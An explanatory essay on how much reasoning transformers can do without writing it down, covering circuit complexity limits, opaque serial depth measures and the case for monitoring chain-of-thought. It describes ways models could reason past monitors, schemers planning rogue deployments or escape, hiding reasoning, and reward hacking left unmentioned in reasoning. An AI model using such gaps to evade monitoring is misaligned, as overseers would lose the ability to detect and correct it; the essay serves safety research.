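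Merrill and Sabharwal showed that written steps are enough by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token records one step: the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved and its new internal state. In the next pass, the transformer uses attention to calculate the machine's position from its earlier moves and find the symbol it last wrote there. The proof assumes slightly non-standard versions of attention and normalisation, but the limits on what written steps can do also hold for the standard versions.

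Li and colleagues used a simpler construction in which the model evaluates a circuit by writing down the output of one gate at each step. In T steps, it can therefore compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, however deep that circuit is.

Researchers trained small transformers on four tasks, with and without a chain of thought. One task, adding numbers and taking the remainder, is in TC⁰. The other three were composing shuffles, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating circuits, which theorists believe are all serial to some degree. On these three, the models needed very many layers or failed without a chain of thought, but succeeded with one as long as they had more than a small minimum number of layers. A single layer was enough to find whether a sum was odd or even without a chain of thought.

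In these constructions, a written step helps because it carries a result forward, which a meaningless filler token does not do. But the proofs don't require the tokens to be readable. A model could track the cups just as well using a private symbol for each of their 120 possible orders.

### How far a little more depth goes

All these limits assume that the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without bound. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that if a transformer repeats its middle layers so that its depth grows in proportion to log n, where n is the input length, it can track any system with a fixed number of states and tell whether two points in a graph are connected.

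This also shows what a model with a fixed number of layers can do with inputs of limited length. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough to track such a system through 107 steps, and 80 layers are enough for 440,000. For finding connections in a network, the same depths are enough for up to 128 and 2.1 billion points, respectively. The 48 extra layers multiply the number of steps by about 4,000, or twelve doublings, so each doubling takes about four layers. At that rate, a 60-layer model could track the five cups through about 14,000 shuffles in a single forward pass.

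A large transformer could therefore track a realistic number of shuffles without writing anything down, even though this is the standard example of a problem that transformers can't solve. To track a million shuffles, a model might need to write down the order only about 70 times, so a monitor might see none of the 14,000 shuffles between one line and the next.

A wider model can't easily make up for missing layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a model with a fixed number of layers would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in n. The table of merged shuffles illustrates why. Merging 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes ten rounds and a table of 14,400 entries. Merging them in groups of four would take only five rounds, but the table would need 120⁴ entries, about 207 million. Merging them in groups of 32 would take two rounds and a table of more than 10⁶⁶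 entries.

A model that could in principle track the cups won't necessarily learn to. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers of different depths on hard tracking tasks, and the depth needed for training to succeed closely matched the theory. But they trained these models only on that kind of task, and training mostly on ordinary text puts less pressure on a language model to use its layers for tracking cups.

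### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

A little extra depth is enough to solve shuffles, so Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition of a serial problem. They call a problem inherently serial if an ordinary computer can solve it in polynomial time but no circuit of polynomial size and depth bounded by a power of log n can. These are the problems in P but outside NC. The five-cup problem is parallel by this definition, and P-complete problems are serial if NC and P differ.

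"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" (ICLR 2026) proposes that many important machine learning tasks are inherently serial, so adding parallel computing power won't be enough to solve them. Its examples include mathematical reasoning, simulating physical systems and making a sequence of decisions.

Predicting where colliding balls end up can be at least as hard as working out the output of a logic circuit, which is P-complete. In principle, someone could arrange the balls so that their collisions act as logic gates, with a ball arriving at a certain place representing 1 and no ball representing 0. Predicting where the balls end up would then include working out the circuit's output. Most balls on a real table aren't arranged like that, and their paths may be much easier to predict.

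Liu and colleagues also proved a theorem about diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many rounds. If the network that removes the noise is limited to TC⁰, the whole process can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with an unlimited number of rounds. Although each round uses the output of the one before, the model doesn't gain serial depth with every round, because extra rounds only bring the output closer to the same target distribution. When the output has a fixed size, a fixed number of rounds already comes close enough.

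The theorem applies only to a well-trained network with the usual training objective, and only if the output doesn't grow with the problem. A text diffusion model may write longer passages for harder problems, so the theorem doesn't rule out a gain there. Liu and colleagues say the evidence so far doesn't suggest a strong gain.

*The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) later tested the hypothesis on video. Three of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis worked on this study. They and Diaz Chao trained diffusion models on simulated balls that strike one another. The models did worse as the chain of collisions grew longer, even with more rounds of noise removal. This fits the hypothesis, though a model may also do badly on long chains because small errors add up from one collision to the next.

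### Which parts are still unproved

The proof that transformers lie in TC⁰ needs no unproven assumption, but to conclude that they can't track five cups through an unlimited number of shuffles, we have to assume that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis needs a different assumption, that NC ≠ P. Theorists proved in the 1980s that constant-depth circuits without counting gates can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, but they have no comparable result for circuits with counting gates. A modest-looking improvement to existing bounds would separate TC⁰ from NC¹, but nobody had published one by August 2026.

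As far as the public record shows, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ and NC ≠ P were both still open in early December 2026, even though AI systems had solved many open problems that autumn. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, which settled 372 problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) catalogues the release's results in theoretical computer science. They include a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with logarithmic memory, but no separation of TC⁰ from NC¹.

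The more famous question of P versus NP was also open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough here, since TC⁰, NC¹ and NC all lie inside P.

A widely used hardness assumption can be false, as one proved to be that same autumn. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables has a solution takes time 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's October algorithm decides this with an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers had valued the hypothesis because so many other hardness results followed from it.

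A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had long regarded as a preliminary step toward it. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the first result and raised it to 96% after the second. These events are weak evidence about TC⁰ and NC¹, but they make it harder to trust a conjecture just because no one has disproved it in decades.

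If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, a fixed number of layers could be enough for a transformer to track cups through any number of shuffles, but the transformer might still be far too wide to build. The practical limits would then depend on the size of the smallest shallow circuit for the task, and these classes allow any polynomial size.

### Approximate answers and shortcuts

The theorems also concern whether a model can answer every input correctly. The general theorems don't rule out a model that gets 99% of cases right, which may be just as useful or just as dangerous.

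If a shallow circuit could track the cups through most random series of shuffles, we could use it to build a shallow method for all series. Given a particular series, we would add a random shuffle after each original one and undo it just before the next. We would then merge the added shuffles with their neighbours, which takes very little depth because all the merging happens at once. The result looks like an ordinary random series, so the circuit would usually handle it correctly. Repeating this with new random shuffles and taking the most common answer would give the right answer almost every time.

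Ordinary text, however, rarely looks like a series of random shuffles. Suppose a meeting in a story moves from Monday to Thursday, then to Tuesday, then to Friday. To know the day, a model needs only the last change, which attention can find in one step. Similarly, if every hundredth instruction were "put the cups back in alphabetical order", a model could ignore everything before the latest reset. Models may also have memorised common combinations of steps, and the position of one cup is easier to guess than the order of all five.

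Measurements on earlier models fit the theory to some extent. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper cites a study in which GPT-4 did worse on reasoning problems as the chain of dependent steps grew longer. GPT-4 is far behind current models. A longer chain also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so we can't tell from this pattern alone how much of the difficulty came from limited depth.

The chain of 1,024 hashes is much harder to shorten than the chain of 1,024 shuffles. Two shuffles can be merged into one using a small table, because the cups have only 120 possible orders. A hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, far too many for such a table. A plan to steal data has far more possible states than a row of cups, but it has much more structure than a hash, and a model may have seen many similar plans in training. No theorem yet shows that this kind of planning is harder to shorten than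 the shuffles but easier than the hashes.

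## Measuring how much a model can compute between readable steps

The theorems about circuits concern inputs that grow without limit, so we can't use them to determine which of two real models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In March 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues, three researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a measure for this called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a system can carry out between two points that people can read. Anyone who knows a model's design can estimate it before training starts.

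### Circuits with readable points

The definition starts from a circuit whose wires carry numbers stored in a fixed number of bits. A gate can add two numbers, multiply them, or pick the larger or smaller one. It can also apply a function to a single number, such as squaring it or replacing it with zero if it is negative, as long as the function is smooth (strictly, analytic) or made of smooth pieces.

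Many circuits compute the same function, as the running total and the pairwise sum did. The depth of a network that computes a function f is therefore the depth of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C.

Only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters count, which rules out giant lookup tables.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read. If a model writes 1,000 tokens, we can treat the whole answer as one large circuit containing 1,000 copies of the network, with each copy's token feeding into all later copies. For an ordinary chain of thought, the readable points are the prompt and every written token. Each readable point is a function of the readable points that feed directly into it, and opaque serial depth is the greatest depth among these functions. In the Danube example,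 "Sea" is a function of the six tokens before it. Computing that function takes one forward pass, although the model needed two passes to write "Black Sea".

A longer chain of thought therefore adds much serial depth but hardly any opaque serial depth. If each token takes a chain of 10,000 operations, a 1,000-token answer may contain a chain of ten million, but a reader sees a token at least every 10,000 operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to have high serial depth and low opaque serial depth. The KV cache doesn't change the result, because the definition depends on what the model computes from the tokens so far, not on which intermediate results the software stores.

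### Why counting layers is not enough

Circuit depth is harder to measure than the number of layers, but it depends only on what the network computes, so splitting, merging or renaming layers can't change it. Engineers don't have a fixed definition of a layer. A typical transformer layer contains attention, a small network and several normalisations, which rescale a token's list of numbers to a standard size. We could call all this one layer, two or six. The parts also differ in depth: applying a function to each of 5,000 numbers separately takes one round, while adding them up takes 13.

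The disadvantage is that nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. Researchers describe some circuit that computes the same function and calculate its depth, which gives an upper bound. All the figures below are upper bounds of this kind. The true depth could be far lower, and complexity theorists have no good way to rule that out. They can't yet prove that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

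### Paths that go up and to the right

We can picture a model's computation as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, starting with layer 1 at the bottom. Each cell contains one token's activations after one layer. A chain of steps can move from a cell to the one directly above it or, through attention, to a cell further right in the row above. Every move goes up one row because each layer reads the output of the layer below it.

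In a 60-layer model reading "The Danube flows into the", a chain might start at "Danube", go up to layer 20, cross to "into" at layer 21, go up to layer 45, cross to the final "the" at layer 46, and end at layer 60. It passes through 60 layers, the same number as a chain that stays in one column. In a longer text, a chain could cross between columns 40 times and still pass through at most 60 layers. To return to the first layer, the model has to write the next word, "Black", which starts a new column. People can read "Black", so the opaque chain ends there.

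The path picture leads directly to a formula. Let L be the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of each token's list of numbers. Within a layer, the small network and the calculation of queries, keys and values consist mostly of weighted sums of roughly D numbers. All the multiplications in such a sum can happen in one round, and the additions take about log₂ D rounds. Attention also adds up T terms, once to turn the scores into weights and once to average the values, and each of these sums takes log₂ T rounds. A layer contains a fixed number of such sums, so its depth is O(log T + log D). The layers run one after another, which gives

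O(L(log T + log D))

for the whole forward pass. Doubling the number of layers doubles this bound, while doubling the width or the length of the text adds only a few rounds per layer. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit for a transformer had a depth that didn't depend on the length of the prompt at all, but its gates could take any number of inputs. Here a gate takes at most two.

### From a depth of 9 to a depth of 11,662

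Brown-Cohen and colleagues first work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit computes one number.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and again removes negative results (1), for a depth of 4.
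- The output unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total would be 25.

The same method works for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers. The table below adds up one layer, where T is the number of tokens the layer's attention covers.

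| Step in one layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Normalising each token's 5,376 numbers, four times | 4 × 19 = 76 |
| Computing queries, keys and values | 14 |
| Normalising queries and keys | 13 |
| Adding position information and scaling | 3 |
| Multiplying queries by keys | 8 |
| Turning scores into weights (softmax) | 2 + log₂ T |
| Averaging the values | 1 + log₂ T |
| Combining the results of the parallel comparisons | 14 |
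| Small network | 32 |
| Adding the input back, twice | 2 |
| Total | 165 + 2 log₂ T |

In 52 of the layers, attention covers only the latest 1,024 tokens. For these log₂ T is 10, so each has a depth of 185. The other ten layers cover the whole text. Looking up the embeddings, normalising once more at the end and scoring the vocabulary add another 52, so the depth of the model is

52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2 log₂ T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log₂ T.

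At the full length of 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17 and the depth is 11,662. At 1,000 tokens, the depth would be 11,522, about 1% less.

These operations are much smaller than steps of reasoning. Normalisation, which only keeps the numbers at a convenient size, accounts for 89 of the 165 in the last row of the table. Gemma's depth of 11,662 is therefore useful mainly for comparing it with other models, not as a count of the reasoning steps it can take between two tokens.

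### An automatic calculator and the mixture-of-experts comparison

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft their calculations from each model's code, but checking such a calculation by hand can still take several hours. They therefore also published a program that reads the code and computes a bound in a few seconds.

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
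| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program's figures are about 28% too high because it follows the code literally and misses shortcuts. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of six numbers and then adds a constant. The program counts one round to multiply, three to add the products and one to add the constant, for a total of five. But the constant could be included in the sum as a seventh term. Adding seven terms still takes three rounds, so the whole calculation needs only four.

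An overestimate that is nearly the same for every model has little effect on comparisons between models with similar designs. Comparing different designs is harder, for example mixture-of-experts models and dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 11 billion. The program calculated a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense models.

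However, the mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers than Gemma (28 compared with 48) and was measured on a shorter text (512 tokens compared with Gemma's maximum of 128,000). The text length explains little of the gap, since shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens would lower its depth by only about 2%. The number of layers explains roughly two thirds of the gap, since Gemma would have a depth of about 6,600 with 28 layers. The rest may come from details such as how often each model normalises.

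In June the same program produced the opposite result. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) used it to measure Google's newer Gemma 4 models on texts of 256,000 tokens. The program calculated a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for a dense model with 31 billion. This comparison is misleading too. To run faster, the mixture-of-experts code groups tokens going to the same expert, then restores their original order. The program includes this sorting in the depth, although it has no effect on what the model computes.

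We can infer little about experts themselves from either result. Adding experts lets developers increase a model's parameters without adding layers, so a mixture-of-experts model will be shallower than a dense model of the same size if its developers choose to build fewer layers.

### Who decides what is readable

The choice of which points to count as readable can matter far more than any of this arithmetic. For example, Engels and colleagues got a depth of 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, when they treated its intermediate states as unreadable, and 23,571 when they treated them as readable.

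Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point in the computation is readable. The first is to test whether someone who sees only the contents of that point can answer questions about the computation. For example, researchers might add a hint to some prompts and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought which prompts had one. In a harder test, they ask the model to evade the monitor while solving a task it can't solve without a chain of thought.

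The other way to judge whether a point is readable is to look at what training optimised it for. A model trained to predict human writing will tend to use words in their normal sense, because the people who wrote the text did. Later training that rewards only correct results weakens this argument, since it favours any text that helps the model reach those results, readable or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect current reasoning models' chains of thought to remain readable, because this later training still shapes them less than the original training on text. They warn that this could change if developers greatly scale up the later training.

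Researchers can partly test whether a model relies only on the readable meaning of its chain of thought by replacing the chain with a paraphrase that means the same to people. If the model then does worse, it may have been relying on something else in the text, or it may just be unused to the new wording. The test therefore works better after some training on paraphrased text.

A readable intermediate state may not explain how the model reached it. If one state reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7", we know that the model's best guess changed but not why. An ordinary chain of thought often gives the reasons, since it imitates human reasoning, but opaque serial depth doesn't measure whether readable steps include them.

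### NLS depth

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a rule that leaves less to judgement. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, they count a point as readable only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires three things.

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, by imitating text, code, images or something similar.
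- It can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with an obvious meaning, such as the end of a text.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another type of data, for example as a code for its own activations.

These rules also mean that training must not send an error signal from later steps back through a readable point, because that would adjust the point's contents to suit the next layer, whether or not people could still understand them. In ordinary models, the sampling step prevents this because an error signal can't pass backwards through a random choice of one token.

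Natural-language-rooted-node-separated (NLS) depth is the longest path between readable steps in the shallowest circuit that does what the model does. The circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. It may round numbers differently from the model, but a shallower model that merely gets the same test scores doesn't count as equivalent.

The two groups disagree about models that pass on a weighted average of several tokens' embeddings instead of choosing one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard these averages as readable because they still consist of tokens and the training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never received such averages when it learned from text. If a model reasons like this for 1,000 steps, Sheffield and colleagues' measure of its depth is about 1,000 times as high as it would be if the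 averages counted as readable.

For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, which is 2¹⁴, and accepts texts of up to 131,072 tokens, which is 2¹⁷. Its NLS depth is therefore about

126 × (4 × 14 + 17 + 17) = 126 × 90 = 11,340.

Doubling the width would add 504 to this and doubling the length would add 126, while doubling the number of layers would add 11,340.

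The two groups' figures are not comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues count a depth of 1,954 by hand (their approximation gives 1,976), less than half of DeepMind's 4,490. Some of the difference arises because Sheffield and colleagues use more powerful gates. For instance, two 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value, which saves a round in many sums. They also found a shallower circuit. A normalisation multiplies all of a token's numbers by the same factor, so the circuit can start the next multiplication while it is still calculating the factor, and apply the factor afterwards. DeepMind's gates would allow this too, so 4,490 was higher than necessary even by DeepMind's own definition. For models whose design is secret, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated in the same way. Redwood Research has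 proposed opaque serial depth as a baseline for companies' published policies on architecture.

### Depth in open models over time

Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with an NLS depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that, but this is a guess.

Across open models, depth has grown roughly as the number of active parameters (those the model uses for a given token) raised to the power 0.26. By this rule, a model with 16 times as many active parameters is only about twice as deep. Older models fit the same pattern. The approximation above gives GPT-2 a depth of about 3,400. Llama 3.1 405B has 270 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but is only 3.3 times as deep.

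We can use this to make a rough forecast of depth. Under a well-known rule for using compute efficiently, the number of active parameters should grow as the square root of training compute. Depth would then grow as compute to the power of about 1/8, close to the exponent of 0.12 that Fahim and Karim estimated for the best number of layers. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, depth will grow by about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and double every three to four years.

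The forecast assumes that developers keep building standard transformers. They have had little need for deeper ones, because they could get more serial computation by having models write longer chains of thought. A design change could add much more depth at once. Just running all the layers twice for each token would double the depth, an increase equal to three to four years of ordinary growth.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3

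Two recent open models have a much higher NLS depth than their layer counts suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each of them runs the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm twice. The algorithm repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers until its rows and columns are balanced. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200. But the table has only 16 numbers and the algorithm uses no learned parameters, so it can't do any planning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this score a flaw in their definition. Leaving the algorithm out would shorten the model's longest path by only 25%, because another long path avoids it.

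Larger gates would partly solve the problem. If a gate could take two 256-bit values, all 16 numbers would fit into one gate, so the whole algorithm would count as a single step. The definition would then need further rules to stop large gates from absorbing learned parts of the network. Sheffield and colleagues also suggest weighting each path by how much computation it contains, but nobody has yet worked out such a measure.

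Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3 as a version of an earlier model, Kimi Linear, scaled up from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses a type of attention that keeps a running state and updates it with every token, much as a recurrent network does. The updates are simple enough for a circuit to combine many of them in a few rounds, so the model's serial depth doesn't grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The depth is still clearly higher than in a standard transformer of the same size. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning for monitoring, though probably less so than the same depth from extra layers.

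### Garbled text and untrained models

NLS depth also doesn't change when ordinary training makes a model's chain of thought unreadable, because the rule is based on how the model first learned to use its tokens. Suppose a model that tracks the five cups learned in later training to write "apple" for the order BACDE and "river" for ABDCE. Its depth would be the same as if it wrote the orders out. If its developers had instead added new tokens for the 120 orders and let training determine their meanings, the depth would be many times higher, although the text would be equally unreadable in both cases.

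A model could even learn such a code from another model, since the rule allows training on other models' readable outputs, whether or not they are garbled. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest that companies disclose when they train a model on text from a model with high depth.

They left the loophole in deliberately so that developers could calculate the number before training. They considered requiring the text to stay legible, but developers might then train their models to write tidy English, which could make the chain of thought less honest. A low NLS depth therefore means only that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that started out with ordinary meanings, not that the reasoning is readable.

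Depth also sets only an upper limit on serial computation between tokens, and a model may do far less. A network with random parameters has about the same depth as a trained network of the same design, but it can't reason at all. Two trained models of equal depth may also differ greatly in how much they can work out between two tokens, because that depends on what they have learned. Models may therefore be getting better at unwritten reasoning even if their depth is stable. In principle, they could improve for years without extra layers by learning to use their existing layers better.

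Depth also doesn't measure how much a model computes in parallel. Wider layers let a model consider more possibilities at once with almost no increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues say many dangerous tasks seem to need a lot of serial reasoning, because a schemer might have to develop and revise one strategy, and they hope many harmful actions are difficult without it. But they accept that an AI could do some harmful things without much serial reasoning, and limited depth gives no protection against those.

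An alternative is to test what models can do when they aren't allowed to write any reasoning. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it is only possible once the model exists. The results also depend on how testers try to get the model's best performance. If they put in too little effort, they may miss an ability the model has, including one it is hiding. Training the model heavily on the test tasks may instead create an ability it didn't have.

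## The argument that dangerous reasoning would have to be written down

A limit on unwritten reasoning helps overseers only if dangerous plans require more reasoning than the limit allows, and if someone can understand the reasoning that the model writes down. Researchers took an interest in written reasoning well before anyone measured the limit. In August 2022, AI safety researcher Tamera Lanham proposed "externalised reasoning oversight", which meant making a language model think out loud, then checking its reasoning as well as its answers for signs of deception or power-seeking.

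At the time, chain of thought was mainly a prompting technique that raised scores on logic and maths problems. To make it useful for safety, Lanham wanted tests of whether the written reasoning produces the answer, models that pass those tests, and tools that scan the reasoning and block an action if they find something wrong. Lanham also considered training models to reason in approved ways, but warned that they might learn to disguise their reasoning. Anticipating later work on serial depth, Lanham also suggested that a model with fewer layers should depend more on what it writes, because it can do less serial computation internally.

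### Necessity and propensity

Three years later, Korbak and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, made the case more fully. They gave two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model is doing. A model may have to write its reasoning down because it can't do the task otherwise, which they call necessity. It may also tend to do so even when it doesn't have to, which they call propensity. For example, a model that writes "Let's hack" before copying a test's expected result into its code probably didn't need to write that.

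They couldn't say how much each had contributed to the success of monitoring so far. The difference matters because a model can lose the propensity without losing any ability, such as when it learns that someone is reading its reasoning or when training rewards shorter text. A misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might also deliberately keep its thoughts out of the text. Redwood Research compares this with an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which the models involved had a motive to tamper with their own transcripts.

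Serial depth bears only on necessity. The argument from necessity has four premises:

1. A model can do only a limited amount of serial reasoning without writing it down.
2. The harms of most concern need more serial reasoning than that.
3. The rest of the reasoning can pass only through the text.
4. People, or monitors working for them, can understand the text.

Korbak and colleagues sum up much of this as the "externalised reasoning property", meaning that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. They leave open whether causing the most serious harms is difficult enough to require a chain of thought.

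### What the architecture guarantees

An ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth limits how much it can reason without writing, but nobody knows how to convert that limit from arithmetic operations into steps of a plan. Korbak and colleagues expect the limit to matter less as models become able to do more complex reasoning in their activations, since fewer tasks will then require them to write.

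The wiring also supports the premise that longer reasoning has to go through text, as long as "text" includes everything the model writes and reads. Many models now work as agents, using a computer to carry out tasks. Suppose an agent has to find a document in an unfamiliar set of folders. It can open a folder, read its contents and open another, and each forward pass only has to choose the next folder. After 200 folders, the agent has completed a long serial process while writing hardly any reasoning, because the computer kept track of the agent's place.

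A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss most of that search, but one that also reads the agent's commands and their results would see every step. Redwood Research likewise counts text notes and text messages between agents as readable points, so they add nothing to opaque serial depth. A memory that stored activations and fed them back later would increase it, because the model could then continue a chain of reasoning that no one had been able to read.

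### Which harms need a long plan

Redwood Research uses the term "serially-loaded concerning tasks" for harmful projects that seem to require a lot of serial reasoning. Its examples are starting a rogue deployment inside an AI company (running a model there without the usual safeguards), performing well in training to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. People would stop a model attempting any of these if they noticed. The model would have to predict their checks and revise its plan when something unexpected happened, and each revision would depend on the one before.

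Korbak and colleagues also think that many of the most severe risks probably require extended reasoning, especially where a model has to plan ahead and avoid detection. This is a judgement, and no one has proved it.

Some harmful acts need no plan. Suppose a company has an AI system review changes to the software that runs a power station, and the system approves a change it recognizes as dangerous. The system outputs a single word, which it may choose in a single forward pass. The damage depends on what the software controls and very little on how long the system reasoned. As companies trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks, more harms will need no plan. A monitor could still catch the bad approval by examining the software change itself.

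A model may also have learned a plan in training, and opaque serial depth does not count training computation. Carrying out a familiar plan can take far fewer steps than inventing it, much as a chess player can play a memorised opening without working out why the moves are good. Developers can also train a model to do several steps of its former chain of thought within one forward pass, without changing the model's opaque serial depth.

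Redwood Research points to a related danger in distillation, where developers train one model on the outputs of another. A shallow model might pick up a skill that it could never have developed alone, or at least not while people monitored its outputs, because a deeper model had already done the long reasoning. However, a stored plan is unlikely to fit a new situation exactly. A model that had absorbed a general strategy for escaping from company computers would still have to adapt it to the computers and staff of a particular company, which may take many dependent steps.

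The other way to save steps is to weigh many options in parallel. A wide model could in principle score 1,000 possible actions at once and pick the best in ten rounds of pairwise comparison, which adds very little depth. This works for short plans, since a plan with three stages and ten options at each stage has only 1,000 versions. With 20 stages there are 10²⁰ versions, far too many for any model to compare in parallel, so the model has to develop one strategy in detail, as Redwood argues.

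Trained judgement weakens this argument somewhat. A strong chess player often sees a good move without going through the alternatives, and a model might likewise recognise a promising plan without comparing it with others. The premise is most convincing for long projects in unfamiliar circumstances, where a model can't rely on habit and has to respond to opponents. It is false for some harms, and we don't know whether it holds for the many in between.

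### Rationalisation and computation

The last premise, that people can understand the text, has been easier to test. Models tend to use words in their normal sense because they learned from human writing. But clear text can still mislead if it reflects little of how the model reached its answer.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), builds on a distinction from an earlier 2025 paper between chain of thought as rationalisation and chain of thought as computation. If a model can answer a question in one forward pass, it may settle on the answer first and then write plausible reasons for it. If the task is too hard for that, the model needs the intermediate results in the text to get the answer. For example, a model asked whether 91 is prime may remember that it isn't, and anything it writes about factors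 could be rationalisation. To multiply two ten-digit numbers, it will probably have to use the partial products it writes down.

*Faithfulness* usually means how well a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues argue that we can't measure it directly, because nobody can read a model's internal computation well enough to compare the two. Safety researchers only need a monitor to be able to detect misbehaviour from the text, even if the text leaves out a great deal. So far, models have had difficulty hiding their reasoning from a monitor when a task requires them to write it down.

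The paper itself measures how readable models' reasoning is when they aren't trying to hide anything. Another model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and on coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. To check the grader, the researchers garbled some texts, which lowered their legibility scores, and removed steps from others, which lowered their coverage scores. They then graded the chains of thought behind five reasoning models' correct answers to very hard questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum score for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average coverage ranged from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

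These scores are reassuring about garbled text, at least in 2025 models, but less reassuring about omissions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that a chain of thought can contain everything needed to reach an answer even when the model takes the answer straight from the prompt. Emmons and colleagues chose hard questions to make this less likely. But a chain of thought with full coverage could still omit a factor that influenced the model if a person could reach the answer without it.

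A readable plan can also be harmful without containing a harmful thought. Suppose an AI system plans a new dam and never considers the village downstream. Its written reasoning may be complete and honest, and a monitor looking for bad intentions would find none. To notice the danger, the monitor would have to work out the plan's consequences. Monitoring written reasoning therefore helps mainly when people would object to the reasoning if they read it.

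### Hints that models use but don't mention

The best-known evidence against relying on a model's written reasoning comes from experiments with hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and information that the model shouldn't have had. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it.

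Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Models that learned in training to exploit hints this way mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged a hint that influenced their answer ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%.

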